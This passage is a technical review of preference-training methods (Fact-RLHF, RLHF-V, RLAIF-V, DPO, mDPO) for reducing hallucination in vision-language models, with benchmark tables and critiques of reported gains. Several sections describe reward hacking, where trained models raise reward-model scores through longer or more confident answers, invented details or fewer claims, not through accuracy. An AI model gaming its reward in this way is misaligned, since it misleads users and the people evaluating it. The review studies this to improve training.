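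The reinforcement learning algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model in training, called the policy, writes an answer to each question, and the reward model scores it. A third network, the value model, estimates the score. PPO makes the answer's tokens more probable if the actual score is above the estimate and less probable if it is below. PPO also limits how much the policy can change in one update. Training took about 500 steps with 512 answers each.

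The policy is supposed to maximize

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the tuned model it started as. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the starting model's. Sun and colleagues set β to 0.1. If the policy is 20 times as likely as the starting model to give an answer, the penalty for that answer is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3. A change that raises the reward by 0.8 would still be worth making.

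This penalty stops the policy from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, but it does little to prevent hallucination. A fluent sentence about a cup that isn't in the image was already fairly probable under the starting model, so generating it incurs almost no penalty.

### How the plain version went wrong

Reward hacking occurs when a policy's score from a reward model rises but humans don't judge its answers to be better. In preliminary experiments, Sun and colleagues found that the reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the policy's answers. They attribute this to the tuned model that the reward model was copied from, which already matched images and text poorly. If a cup in an image is too small for the policy to detect, a reward model with the same kind of encoder will probably miss it too.

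The answers also became longer. Long answers can look more helpful to both people and automated judges. If the reward model rewards the added detail without penalizing the added errors, the policy can raise its score by writing more.

The tests of the 7-billion-parameter model show the result. Fact-RLHF, in the last row, is the team's remedy.

| Training | Reward model | MMBench | POPE (F1) | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench (0 to 6) |
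|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | none | 52.1 | 82.7 | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Plain RLHF | 7B | 50.8 | 82.7 | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| Plain RLHF | 13B | 48.9 | 82.7 | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| Fact-RLHF | 13B | 51.4 | 81.5 | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Plain RLHF with the larger reward model raised the LLaVA-Bench score by seven points but left the MMHal-Bench score unchanged. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the policy writing longer answers instead of more accurate ones. The two middle rows suggest that a stronger reward model doesn't fix the problem by itself. The 13B reward model had a larger language model and took images at a higher resolution, but it only improved the policy's score on LLaVA-Bench, whose judge isn't given the images.

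### Fact-RLHF: captions and two rule-based terms

Fact-RLHF gives its reward model facts about the image that people have already written, so the method needs no new human labels. These facts are five captions for each COCO photo and three rationales for each A-OKVQA question. If the captions describe a plain slice of toast, the reward model can catch an answer that mentions jam even if it can't recognize the toast well from the image. It is given the facts both when it is trained on the 10,000 comparisons and when it scores the policy's answers, but the policy is not given them.

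Captions can only expose errors about things they mention, a limit that GPT-4 also faces when it grades MMHal-Bench.

The second addition is a rule for yes/no and multiple-choice questions, whose right answers are known. It adds 2 to the reward for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. This is a small, early example of reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

The third addition is a length penalty, equal to the number of tokens in the answer divided by the maximum of 896 and multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient is −40 for detailed descriptions, so 100 extra tokens lower the reward by about 4.5, and −10 for general questions, where they lower it by about 1.1. For questions that require reasoning, the coefficient is +2.5, so 100 extra tokens raise the reward by about 0.3.

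That last setting may explain part of the improvement on LLaVA-Bench. For the 7B model, Fact-RLHF raised the score by about four points each on conversation and description, but by more than fourteen on reasoning, the type of question where training had rewarded length. The reasoning score rose from 95.0 to 109.5, and a score above 100 means that GPT-4 rated LLaVA-RLHF's answers higher than its own reference answers.

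The MMHal-Bench score rose from 1.8 to 2.1. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the captions from that of the two rule-based terms, so we can't tell which of them raised the score.

### Where the "60%" comes from

The paper's abstract reports a 60% improvement on MMHal-Bench "over other baselines", without naming one. In the ablation, the original 7B LLaVA scored 1.3 and the 7B LLaVA-RLHF scored 2.1, a gain of 62%. Most of that gain came from better instruction data, which raised the score to 1.8 before any RLHF. RLHF then raised it from 1.8 to 2.1, or 17%. At 13 billion parameters, RLHF raised the score from 2.43 to 2.53, or 4%. The 13B InstructBLIP, which had no preference training, scored 2.14, slightly more than the 7B LLaVA-RLHF's 2.05 in the detailed results.

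RLHF didn't reduce the share of answers with a hallucination, which was 67% before and 68% after for the 7B model, and 55% before and 57% after for the 13B model. On 96 questions, these are differences of one or two answers, which seem too small to show a real change. The scores could still rise because the MMHal-Bench scale also gives points for being informative, and LLaVA-RLHF gave fuller answers.

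Two examples that the paper presents as successes illustrate this. One is the photo with the sign that welcomes visitors to Houston. Instruction-tuned LLaVA answered that it was taken at the Houston airport. LLaVA-RLHF answered that it was taken in the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport and that the sign gave the airport's name. Houston has more than one airport, so if the sign shows only the slogan quoted in the reference answer, the name is a guess.

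The other example pairs a photo of a parked motorcycle with a question about its rider's gender. LLaVA identified the rider as a woman, and the instruction-tuned version identified the rider as a man. LLaVA-RLHF replied that the image didn't give enough information, and added that the rider could be a man, a woman or someone who identifies as non-binary. This is better than guessing, but the reply doesn't quite state that there is no rider, and MMHal-Bench's scoring is lenient towards this kind of evasion.

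### What it cost, and what stayed the same

RLHF slightly lowered the 7B model's overall score on MMBench, from 52.1 to 51.4, and lowered its logical reasoning score more, from 28.3 to 24.2. The 13B model improved on both, with its overall score rising from 57.5 to 60.1. Sun and colleagues compare the 7B model's losses to the "alignment tax" seen in text models, where preference training reduces some abilities. They expect larger models to avoid it, though two model sizes are not much evidence for a trend.

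F1 on POPE fell by about one point at both model sizes. The models mainly became more inclined to answer no. The 7B model's share of yes answers fell from 47% to 42%, although half of the correct answers are yes. Its accuracy in the adversarial setting rose slightly, from 80.2% to 80.7%.

RLHF barely improved the models' understanding of relations between objects. On the relation-reasoning part of MMBench, the 7B model rose from 37.4 to 39.1 and the 13B model from 54.8 to 56.5. Scores for spatial relations on MMHal-Bench rose by less than 0.1 at either size. The earlier change of instruction data had helped the 13B model much more, raising its relation-reasoning score from 31.3 to 54.8. RLHF probably helped less partly because annotators choosing the less hallucinated answer seldom base their choice on where objects are. Two sampled answers can both misplace the same object, in which case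 comparing them doesn't teach the model where it belongs.

### Later measurements of the same model

Yu and colleagues got weaker results when they tested LLaVA-RLHF. Their human raters found hallucinations in 72.6% of its answers, a lower rate than for the original LLaVA (80.8%) but higher than for LLaVA-1.5 (61.0%), which had no preference training. In one of their examples, someone asks what time of day a photo of a kitchen was taken. LLaVA-RLHF's answer is correct (daytime), but it includes a three-paragraph argument that the bottles, cups and bowls support this because people use such things more during the day.

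LLaVA-RLHF did better on invented objects in long descriptions. On Object HalBench, 38.1% of its descriptions contained at least one, compared with 46.3% for LLaVA-1.5. This fits Fact-RLHF's use of image captions. Captions of COCO photos are a good guide to COCO's object types, which are all that Object HalBench counts, but a poor guide to most other details.

*RLAIF-V* measured the 13B model again and reported an MMHal-Bench score of 2.02, below the original 2.53. A different version of the GPT-4 judge could explain some of the gap. The paper also compared models with GPT-4V on 99 questions from its own benchmark. LLaVA-RLHF's trustworthiness win rate was 26.3%, while the smaller 7B LLaVA-1.5 reached 36.9%.

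These comparisons don't isolate the effect of RLHF, because LLaVA-1.5 also differs in other ways. But they show that ordinary improvements to a model could reduce hallucination more than this first attempt at RLHF did.

### Reward models with more data and written critiques

Later researchers kept the learned reward model and tried to improve it. For *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected 120,000 comparison pairs covering photos, charts, mathematics, video and safety. More than 50 annotators worked for two months, and questions that called for long answers took over eight minutes each on average. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that reward models trained on narrower data, including Sun's, give poor signals outside natural photos and everyday conversation.

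Their reward model writes a critique of the answer before scoring it, which it learned to do from the annotators' explanations. They tested several versions on 170 pairs from their own dataset. A version trained to give only a score picked the better answer 75% of the time. Training on the annotators' brief explanations raised this to 79%, and training on versions of those explanations expanded by GPT-4o raised it to 85%. When the model was given a human critique at test time, it reached 93%. Much of the remaining room for improvement was therefore in finding the faults, and relatively little was in turning them into a score.

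The team used its pairs and reward model to train LLaVA-OneVision-7B with a variant of DPO. The MMHal-Bench score rose from 3.22 to 4.08, a much larger gain than LLaVA-RLHF's, but the hallucination rate stayed at 38.54%. Other measures improved modestly, with the share of captions containing an invented object falling from 44.0% to 41.7%. As with LLaVA-RLHF, preference training made answers more informative more than it reduced how often they contained something false.

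### How often reward models choose the accurate answer

A reward model's reported accuracy depends heavily on how hard the pairs are. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) trained a small reward model on hallucination preferences, and it chose the better answer in 82% of held-out pairs. That accuracy is high enough to be useful, but held-out pairs resemble the training data.

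To build *VL-RewardBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) had four small VLMs judge a large pool of pairs, kept those that all four misjudged, and checked the labels by hand. Of the final 1,250 pairs, 749 concern hallucination. On these, GPT-4o chose correctly 67.6% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro 72.5%, and the open Qwen2-VL-72B only 32.8%, far below the 50% that guessing would give. The reward model from *MM-RLHF* scored 50.5%, compared with 85% on familiar data.

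Some scores fall below chance partly because of how the pairs were selected, since models related to the four filter models tend to make the same mistakes. On randomly chosen pairs, Gemini models exceeded 95%. The hard pairs still matter because training pushes a policy towards answers that its reward model scores too highly. A reward model that judges 95% of ordinary pairs correctly can therefore do worse on the answers the policy learns to give.

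Judges in this test made more errors on whether an object was present than on reasoning. GPT-4o-mini was wrong on 67.9% of the pairs about existence, while the average error rate on reasoning pairs was 41.8%. Taking a majority vote over repeated judgements helped GPT-4o slightly and made Qwen2-VL-72B worse. Systematic errors would explain this, because voting reinforces the answer a judge already tends to give.

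Progress since then is hard to track because the tests keep changing. The best models reached 72% on Multimodal RewardBench, which Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) built from 5,211 expert-labelled pairs. On its successor, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 reach 70–76% and the best open models about 64%, according to *MJ1* (2026). But the successor also covers image generation and editing, as the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) explains, so its scores don't directly measure whether a judge notices false statements about a photo.

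### Poor sight, or a taste for detail?

Sun and colleagues had blamed both the reward model's weak visual perception and its bias toward long answers. Two papers from 2026 suggest that the second problem is at least as serious in later judge models, and that the bias isn't really toward length.

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, tested six models as judges with the image removed. GPT-4o's accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell only from 61.1% to 57.9%, and none of the six lost more than about four points. In one example, the question is what a park is called, and the photo doesn't show the name. One answer points this out, while the other invents a name and claims that it is inscribed on a bench. The judge picks the answer with the invented name, although the same model answers that the name can't be determined when asked directly.

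They measured this tendency as a judge's accuracy when the better answer is the more informative one, minus its accuracy when the better answer is the less informative one. For GPT-4o on VL-RewardBench, the difference was 58.6 points, and it was still 45.5 after they equalized the lengths of the answers. A length penalty like the one in Fact-RLHF would therefore leave most of the bias in place, since a policy can add specific, confident detail without using more words.

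Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, separated the two causes. They paired each correct answer with a copy that changed only a visual detail, such as a colour or a count, and kept the reasoning plausible. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to prefer the correct answer in 30.5% of cases. In just under half of these failures, it also got the detail wrong when asked about it directly, so it had misperceived the image. In the rest, it answered the direct question correctly but still failed to prefer the correct answer.

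Training can teach a judge to use visual information it already picks up. Park and colleagues trained a 7B judge to rank correct answers first, answers with a visual error second, and answers with both a visual error and wrong reasoning last. It chose correctly in 85.7% of cases, up from 76.6% before this training. Zou and colleagues improved results by up to 9.8% without training, by having the judge correct the answers against the image and then compare them with the corrected version. The judge in *MJ1* records its observations of the image before checking the claims in each answer.

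### Newer judges

The most recent audit, *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026), tested nine judges on step-by-step solutions to questions about charts, diagrams and other images. The researchers altered one visual claim in each solution and checked whether the judge scored the original higher. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so 87% of the time, GPT-4o 65% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 50%. Ties count as failures, so a score of 50% doesn't necessarily mean the judge was guessing. These figures are averages over four datasets, two of which contributed only 16 and 22 items.

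VisualPRM-8B, a small open model trained specifically to score reasoning steps, reached 85%. Scoring each step separately helps locate errors, which a single reward for the whole answer doesn't do. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) uses VisualProcessBench, a benchmark for testing such models that has 26,950 human-labelled steps from 2,866 solutions.

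Khanbayov and Kurban also edited the images so that the false claim became true, and checked whether the verdict changed to match. After they subtracted changes that also occurred with irrelevant edits, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.70 and GPT-4o 0.43. They warn that a low score doesn't prove a judge ignores the picture, since it may have missed the edit. Llama 3.2 Vision detected every altered claim in one dataset but scored 0.00 on the edited images.

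Eight of the nine judges were a generation behind the newest models, so the result for Gemini 3.5 Flash is probably the best guide to what current reward models can do. Its 13% error rate on a single planted mistake is well below GPT-4o's 35%, but a policy that trains on thousands of questions will meet many such mistakes. *VIABLE* (2026) tested judges for systems that assist visually impaired people and found that the judges had trouble diagnosing specific faults and were vulnerable to adversarial changes. It advises against using them to provide rewards in safety-critical assistance without checking them first.

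## RLHF-V and RLAIF-V: correcting single claims, first by people and then by models

A person who compares two long answers has to weigh all their merits and faults at once. The crowdworkers for LLaVA-RLHF did this without marking which phrases were false. For RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues had annotators rewrite the false parts of an answer and leave the rest alone, instead of comparing answers. In 2024 an overlapping team introduced *RLAIF-V*, which replaced the human checkers with an open VLM that judged one claim at a time.

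### What a ranking mixes together

Yu and colleagues treat the difference between a preferred answer and a rejected one as a sum of three parts:

difference = true preference + shallow bias + noise

True preference covers what people care about, such as accuracy. Shallow bias is any feature that is more common in preferred answers even though nobody was judging it, such as a favourite word. Noise is variation in wording that doesn't change the meaning.

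Suppose a worker prefers a description because it reads a clock correctly, and the description also opens with "The image features". The preference label credits the opening as much as the clock reading. Random associations like this average out over many pairs, though that takes more data. Systematic bias doesn't average out, and a model that learns it can end up reward hacking. A ranking also doesn't provide the best answer, so if both descriptions misread the clock, the model still isn't given the right time.

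A correction avoids most of this, because the two answers in the pair match word for word outside the corrected segments. The roughly 1,400 corrected answers from Muffin, the base model, averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments each. Fewer than half of the corrections were about objects. The rest were mostly about positions, numbers, attributes and actions, so a method that learned from all of them should reduce these errors as well as invented objects.

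### Deriving DPO

LLaVA-RLHF needed a reward model and a value model on top of the VLM itself. RLHF-V trains on the pairs directly with a version of DPO, which came from work on text models. The derivation starts from the goal that PPO also pursues, the highest average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. For any given reward, this goal has an exact solution:

P_best(answer) = P_ref(answer) × e^(reward / β) ÷ Z

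P_ref is the probability under the starting model, which DPO calls the reference. Z makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, and it depends on the image and question but not on the answer. The formula gives more probability to answers with higher reward, and a smaller β lets the probabilities move further from the reference.

Nobody can compute Z in practice, because it sums over every possible answer. But taking logarithms and rearranging turns the formula into an expression for the reward:

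reward = β × log(P_best(answer) ÷ P_ref(answer)) + β × log Z

The loss for training a reward model depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same question. Both rewards contain the same β × log Z, so it cancels. Putting the model in training in the place of P_best gives the DPO loss:

loss = − log σ(β × L_better − β × L_worse), where L = log(P_model(answer) ÷ P_ref(answer))

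Suppose β is 0.1, and training has moved the log-ratio L to +2 for the better answer and −3 for the worse one. The better answer now has about 7.4 times its original probability, and the worse one has about a twentieth of its original probability. The difference in rewards is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5. The probability of preferring the better answer is σ(0.5) = 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62 = 0.47. Before training, both log-ratios were 0, so the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69.

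Each training step raises the better answer's log-probability and lowers the worse one's, with a weight proportional to one minus the winning probability. In the example, this weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.38, so pairs have less influence as the model learns to separate them.

DPO has two weaknesses that matter below. First, its loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the better and worse answers, so log-ratios of −1 and −6 give the same loss as +2 and −3, even though the better answer has become less probable in the first case. Second, the answer pairs are fixed in advance. PPO scores new answers as the model changes, but DPO keeps training on old ones, which may contain mistakes the model no longer makes or never made.

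### More weight on the corrected words

In ordinary DPO, the log-probability of an answer is the sum over its tokens, each counting equally. When only a few tokens differ between two answers, most of that sum comes from text that nobody corrected. Yu and colleagues therefore changed the sum:

log P(answer) = (sum over unchanged tokens + γ × sum over corrected tokens) ÷ N

RLHF-V sets γ, the weight on each corrected token, to 5. The score is divided by N, the number of unchanged tokens plus five times the number of corrected ones, so that longer answers don't get higher scores. If four tokens in a 64-token answer are corrected, equal weights would give them 4/64 of the total weight, or about 6%. With γ at 5, they get 20/80, or 25%.

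The full recipe also includes the fine-tuning on VQAv2's human-written answers described earlier, and it drops random cropping, a common way of adding variety to training images. A crop can cut the dog out of a photo whose description still mentions the dog, and the model then learns to describe something it can't see.

### What the corrections changed

Human raters examined answers to 146 prompts, 50 of them from Object HalBench and 96 from MMHal-Bench. The share of answers with any hallucination fell from 74.7% for Muffin to 55.5% for RLHF-V. The paper's abstract gives the reduction as 34.8%, which is the relative fall in answers with an object error, from 33.6% to 21.9%. The relative fall for hallucinations of any kind is 26%. Yu and colleagues also tested parts of the recipe separately:

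| Training | Any hallucination | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 74.7% | 33.6% | 16.4% | 26.0% |
| VQAv2 fine-tuning only | 65.1% | 34.3% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| Corrections with ordinary DPO | 57.5% | 21.9% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| Corrections with weighted DPO (RLHF-V) | 55.5% | 21.9% | 7.5% | 14.4% |

Half of the overall improvement came from training on VQAv2, before training on any corrections. The corrections then lowered object and position errors, which VQAv2 had not. The extra weight on corrected words looks much less important. It improved the overall rate by two points, or three answers out of 146, and number errors got slightly worse.

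On Object HalBench, the share of RLHF-V's descriptions with an invented object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%, slightly below GPT-4V's 13.6%. But in the human evaluation, raters still found errors in more than half of RLHF-V's answers.

RLHF-V seems less prone to hallucinating objects that merely fit the scene. Yu and colleagues took the ten most common objects in each of four kinds of scene and compared how often models hallucinated them across all images and in images of that scene. LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated typical living-room objects 25.2% of the time across all images and 41.8% of the time in living rooms, compared with 5.5% and 8.0% for RLHF-V. Averaged over the four scenes, the increase from all images to the matching scene was 9.2 points for LLaVA-1.5, 5.0 for GPT-4V and 1.7 for RLHF-V.

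Corrections also needed fewer labels than rankings. With 200 corrected answers, the model reached about the same hallucination rate as with over 2,000 ranked pairs from LLaVA-RLHF. Some of this advantage may arise because the corrections fixed Muffin's own mistakes, while the ranked pairs came from a different model. When the team used its corrections to train the original LLaVA, the hallucination rate fell by only a relative 5.9%.

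A further experiment shows why it helps to start from the model's own answers. The researchers fine-tuned RLHF-V on 1,200 image descriptions written by GPT-4V, which processes images at a much higher resolution. The model then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects as before, and the share of its answers containing a hallucination went back up from 55.5% to 75.3%. It had copied GPT-4V's level of detail without being able to detect that much detail in the images.

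### RLAIF-V: a model checks each claim

Paying people to correct every new model's mistakes is expensive, and a weaker open model makes a poor judge of whole answers. *RLAIF-V* gets around this by giving the judge a much easier task. One round of the method goes as follows:

1. The model in training writes several answers to the same image and request, with the same settings and different random seeds. The answers then differ in content but share a style, which keeps shallow bias small.
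2. A text model splits each answer into single factual claims, leaving out opinions, and turns each claim into a yes/no question such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
3. An open VLM, the labeller, looks at the image and answers each question. If it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes", the claim counts as rejected.
4. The answer with fewer rejected claims becomes the preferred one. The researchers keep at most two pairs per request and filter them so that preferred and rejected answers differ by less than a word in average length.
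5. The model trains on the pairs with DPO. The next round starts with new answers from the updated model.

The team ran four rounds with 4,000 requests each. Generating new answers in each round reduces the problem of stale pairs. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, collecting the feedback took 48 hours on eight A100 GPUs, and training took six hours.

Splitting answers into claims improved both the labels and the model trained on them. When the labeller scored each answer as a whole, people agreed with 66.7% of the resulting pairs. After training on those pairs, 53.1% of the model's descriptions contained an invented object, compared with 54.5% before this training. When the labeller scored claims separately in the same experiment, agreement rose to 96.7% and the share of descriptions with an invented object fell to 20.6%. The agreement figures are somewhat inflated because a pair counts as correct if people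 consider the two answers equally good.

In the first full run, LLaVA-NeXT, a VLM with 34 billion parameters, labelled the answers of LLaVA-1.5. In the second, OmniLMM, with 12 billion parameters, labelled its own answers.

| Model | Descriptions with an invented object (Object HalBench) | Answers with any hallucination (human raters) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 54.5% | 67.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B after RLAIF-V | 10.5% | 44.5% |
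| LLaVA-NeXT 34B (labeller) | 12.6% | 53.4% |
| OmniLMM 12B | 19.4% | 52.7% |
| OmniLMM 12B after RLAIF-V, labelling itself | 4.5% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4V | 13.6% | 45.9% |

LLaVA-1.5 ended up below its own labeller on both measures, and OmniLMM improved with no stronger model to learn from. This is possible because a model that wrongly mentions a cup while writing a long description may still answer no when asked directly whether there is a cup. The method uses the direct answers as training data to correct the descriptions. It can't fix a mistake that the model makes in both, so a cup too small for the encoder to detect should remain a problem.

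After DPO, the log-ratio of the probabilities that the trained and reference models assign to a new answer can serve as a reward for that answer. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 OmniLMM answers, with the reward averaged per token, lowered the model's hallucination rate in human evaluation further, from 35.6% to 29.5%.

Human corrections did surprisingly badly in the same framework. When LLaVA-1.5 was trained on the RLHF-V dataset's prompts with RLAIF-V's feedback, 10.1% of its descriptions contained an invented object. Replacing the preferred answers with the human-corrected ones raised this to 25.7%, and training on the original human pairs gave 28.5%. *RLAIF-V* suggests that the human-corrected answers reintroduced shallow patterns because they no longer came from the same source as the rejected answers. The released RLHF-V dataset also contained no answers by LLaVA-1.5 7B, so the source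 of the mistakes may matter more than whether people or models label them.

### Do the models err less by saying less?

On a benchmark built by the RLAIF-V team, GPT-4 compared the trained OmniLMM's answers with GPT-4V's. OmniLMM had a win rate of 58.1% on trustworthiness but only 28.3% overall. Its answers contained fewer errors but were usually less helpful.

One explanation is that step 4 of the method scores an answer by counting its rejected claims, so an answer that makes fewer claims has fewer that can be rejected. The length filter doesn't prevent this, because a model can use the same number of words to describe fewer objects. The team also tried scoring by the percentage of rejected claims, but people agreed with fewer of the pairs (83.3% against 96.7%), and the trained model invented objects about twice as often. RLHF-V may also favor answers with fewer claims, since the natural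 way to correct a mention of an object that isn't there is to delete it.

AMBER's coverage score, the share of visible objects that an answer mentions, is a first check. *MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) collects the scores of several methods. HSA-DPO trains on descriptions in which a model has detected and rewritten the hallucinated sentences. HALVA is another training method for LLaVA-1.5, and Silkie is Qwen-VL-Chat trained on 80,000 preferences judged by GPT-4V.

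| Model | Invented objects (CHAIR) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 7.8% | 51.0% |
| RLHF-V | 6.3% | 46.1% |
| HSA-DPO | 2.1% | 47.3% |
| HALVA | 6.4% | 52.6% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 6.6% | 53.2% |
| Silkie | 5.4% | 55.8% |

RLHF-V's coverage is 4.9 points lower than LLaVA-1.5's, but RLHF-V starts from Muffin, so this isn't a before-and-after comparison. HSA-DPO does start from LLaVA-1.5, and it lost 3.7 points. HALVA and Silkie kept or raised coverage, so preference training doesn't have to lower it, but they also reduced invented objects much less than HSA-DPO did.

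In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) tested four trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 7B, including RLAIF-V. On 500 COCO photos, RLAIF-V cut the share of object mentions that were false from 14.4% to 3.4%. The share of real objects its captions mentioned also fell, from 80.5% to 68.4%. The captions were no shorter (93 words against 90), but they named an average of 2.2 kinds of object instead of 3.2.

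Lee then shortened the untrained model's captions too. At every step, a VLM assigns a score to the token that ends the answer, and adding a constant to that score makes the model stop sooner. Lee chose the constant so that the shortened captions mentioned the same share of real objects as the trained model's. Stopping early lowered the untrained model's share of false mentions to about 7.6%, achieving 61% of RLAIF-V's improvement. It achieved 77% of the improvement from CHAIR-DPO and 86% of that from CSR, two other training methods. On a second set of 500 photos, the three figures were 58%, 61% and 74%.

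Stopping early works so well because hallucinated objects tend to come late in a caption. The trained models had learned something similar. They omitted 3–7% of the real objects that the untrained model mentioned in the first third of its list, but 36–51% of those in the last third. A comparison at equal word counts would not have revealed this, since it reproduced at most 22% of the improvement.

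Mentioning fewer objects explains only part of RLAIF-V's improvement, because at equal coverage its captions still had a false-mention rate 4 to 5 percentage points lower than the untrained model's. On AMBER, where RLAIF-V lost little coverage, early stopping explained only 20% of the improvement. CSR's advantage on AMBER disappeared entirely. When Lee combined precision and coverage into an F1 score on the COCO photos, none of the four methods improved significantly on the model it started from.

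Generating more text does little to recover the lost objects. When Lee made the trained models stop later, 94–96% of the additional object mentions were repeats. A better source was the untrained model's caption of the same photo, which named about half of the objects the trained models had missed. Adding its most confident extra objects restored coverage to within a point of the original, with fewer false objects than the untrained model produced. But only 41–45% of the added objects were in the photo, so some of the trained models' omissions were correct.

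### Errors other than invented objects

The RLHF-V corrections covered positions, numbers and attributes, and the human evaluation of Muffin showed improvements on positions and numbers. Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, got a different result when they trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on an enlarged RLHF-V dataset of 5,700 pairs. Three annotators counted six types of error in descriptions of 100 COCO photos. Ordinary DPO considerably reduced invented objects but increased nearly every other type of error. The total fell only from 155 errors to 137, with descriptions of almost the same length (117 words against 115).

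One possible reason is that a model that names fewer objects in the same number of words describes each in more detail, and any added detail can be wrong. Chen and Li blame language bias, meaning that the model learns the wording of preferred answers more than their relation to the picture. They added a penalty for making answers more probable when the image is absent, which reduced the total to 83 errors. The difference from Yu's results may also come from the data, which were mostly other models' mistakes.

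The same study's automatic scores show that counting hallucinated objects can mislead. Ordinary DPO cut LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR score on AMBER from 8.5% to 3.0% and raised coverage slightly, from 50.5% to 52.7%. But on MMHal-Bench, which covers more than objects, the hallucination rate rose from 59% to 66%.

*RLAIF-V* reports trustworthiness win rates against GPT-4V's answers for each type of question. LLaVA-1.5's win rate rose from 31.0% to 46.0% on general questions about a scene and from 50.0% to 59.8% on fine details. It rose only from 36.8% to 39.5% on relations, and fell from 42.2% to 35.9% on reasoning about attributes. The self-labelled OmniLMM improved on both, from 35.5% to 56.6% on relations and from 48.4% to 55.7% on attributes. With 38 questions on relations and 32 on attributes, only the larger changes deserve much trust. They suggest that feedback on single claims can improve answers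 about relations if the labeller judges those claims well enough.

### From counting errors to checklists

Later methods have mostly kept DPO and changed the data. OPA-DPO (2025) keeps sampling from the latest version of the model. Chen and Li list its CHAIR on AMBER as 2.2%, among the lowest for LLaVA-1.5 7B, but its coverage as 47.9%, down from 50.5% before training.

Old preference data can do a newer model more harm than good. Chen and Li also used ordinary DPO on the RLHF-V pairs to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which Alibaba had already preference-trained. Its CHAIR on AMBER fell from 8.5% to 5.7%, but coverage dropped from 69.5% to 58.2%, and the share of Object HalBench descriptions with an invented object rose from 13.4% to 17.3%. Their own penalty helped only slightly.

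*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues at Huawei, 2026) changed what the feedback measures. For each image and request, strong models draft a checklist of what a good answer should contain, giving each item a reference answer and a weight from 1 to 3. The model in training writes 32 answers, and an open VLM gives each answer no, half or full credit on each item. A preferred answer must satisfy nearly all the essential items, and a rejected one must clearly fall short on some. Leaving out an essential fact now lowers the score as much as getting it wrong, which removes the incentive to say less that counting errors creates.

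They tested this on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, with questions about diagrams, charts and problems that need several steps of reasoning. Average accuracy rose from 81.1% to 82.7%. Choosing the pairs only by whether the final answer was correct lowered it to 75.8%, even though these pairs also came from the model's own answers. A model can misread a chart and still reach the correct final answer, and a checklist might catch that error. On a broader internal benchmark, the perception score rose from 56.3 to 62.8, while the knowledge score fell from 71.9 to 71.3. These tests measure accuracy on set questions, not how often the model adds false details to a free description.

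*Context Blindness in DPO* (2026) still aims to reduce invented objects, but it starts from the question of whether DPO teaches a model to use the relevant information in its input. Its method trains the model to favour the correct answer more strongly when the input contains more of that information.

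## mDPO: why preference training can ignore the picture

Preference training can ignore the photo, even though which of two answers about a photo is better usually depends on it. Wang and colleagues, who developed a variant of DPO called mDPO, tested this with Bunny-v1.0-3B, an open VLM with 3 billion parameters. They used DPO to train two copies of Bunny on the same 10,000 preference pairs from the data behind Silkie, one with the images and one without. On MMHal-Bench, the copy trained without images scored about the same or slightly higher.

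Ordinary DPO helped Bunny only slightly, raising its MMHal-Bench score from 2.11 to 2.28 and lowering its hallucination rate from 58% to 56%, a difference of about two answers out of 96. The experiment therefore compares two small gains, and images might still matter to a method that works better. But Bunny could apparently have made the same gains from text alone. Earlier work often blamed such disappointing results on poor preference data. Wang and colleagues found that adding more pairs didn't help DPO, and they blame DPO's loss function instead.

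### Lowering the loss through wording alone

A training example might pair a photo of two dogs with the question "How many dogs are there?" The preferred answer is "There are two dogs, both lying on the grass", and the rejected one is "Three dogs". To prefer the first answer because it is correct, a model has to count the dogs. But the first answer is also a full sentence with some detail. If preferred answers throughout the data tend to be written that way, the model can learn to prefer the style without counting anything.

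Suppose training makes detailed sentences more probable and short replies less probable for every photo, so that the log-ratio L is again +2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one. As in the earlier example, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47. It would fall just as far if the photo showed three dogs, or if there were no photo. Because DPO gives less weight to pairs the model already separates, a model that learns the style first gets a weaker training signal for counting.

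Pairs like RLHF-V's, whose answers match except for the corrected words, make it harder for a model to learn preferences without using the picture. But it can still do so by learning which words annotators tend to delete.

### The three parts of mDPO

mDPO keeps the DPO loss and adds two terms. If L(answer, image) is the log-ratio for an answer given a particular image, the three parts are:

ordinary DPO = − log σ(β × L(better answer, photo) − β × L(worse answer, photo))

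image pair = − log σ(β × L(better answer, photo) − β × L(better answer, crop))

anchor = − log σ(β × L(better answer, photo) − δ)

The total loss is their sum, with β at 0.1 and δ at 0.

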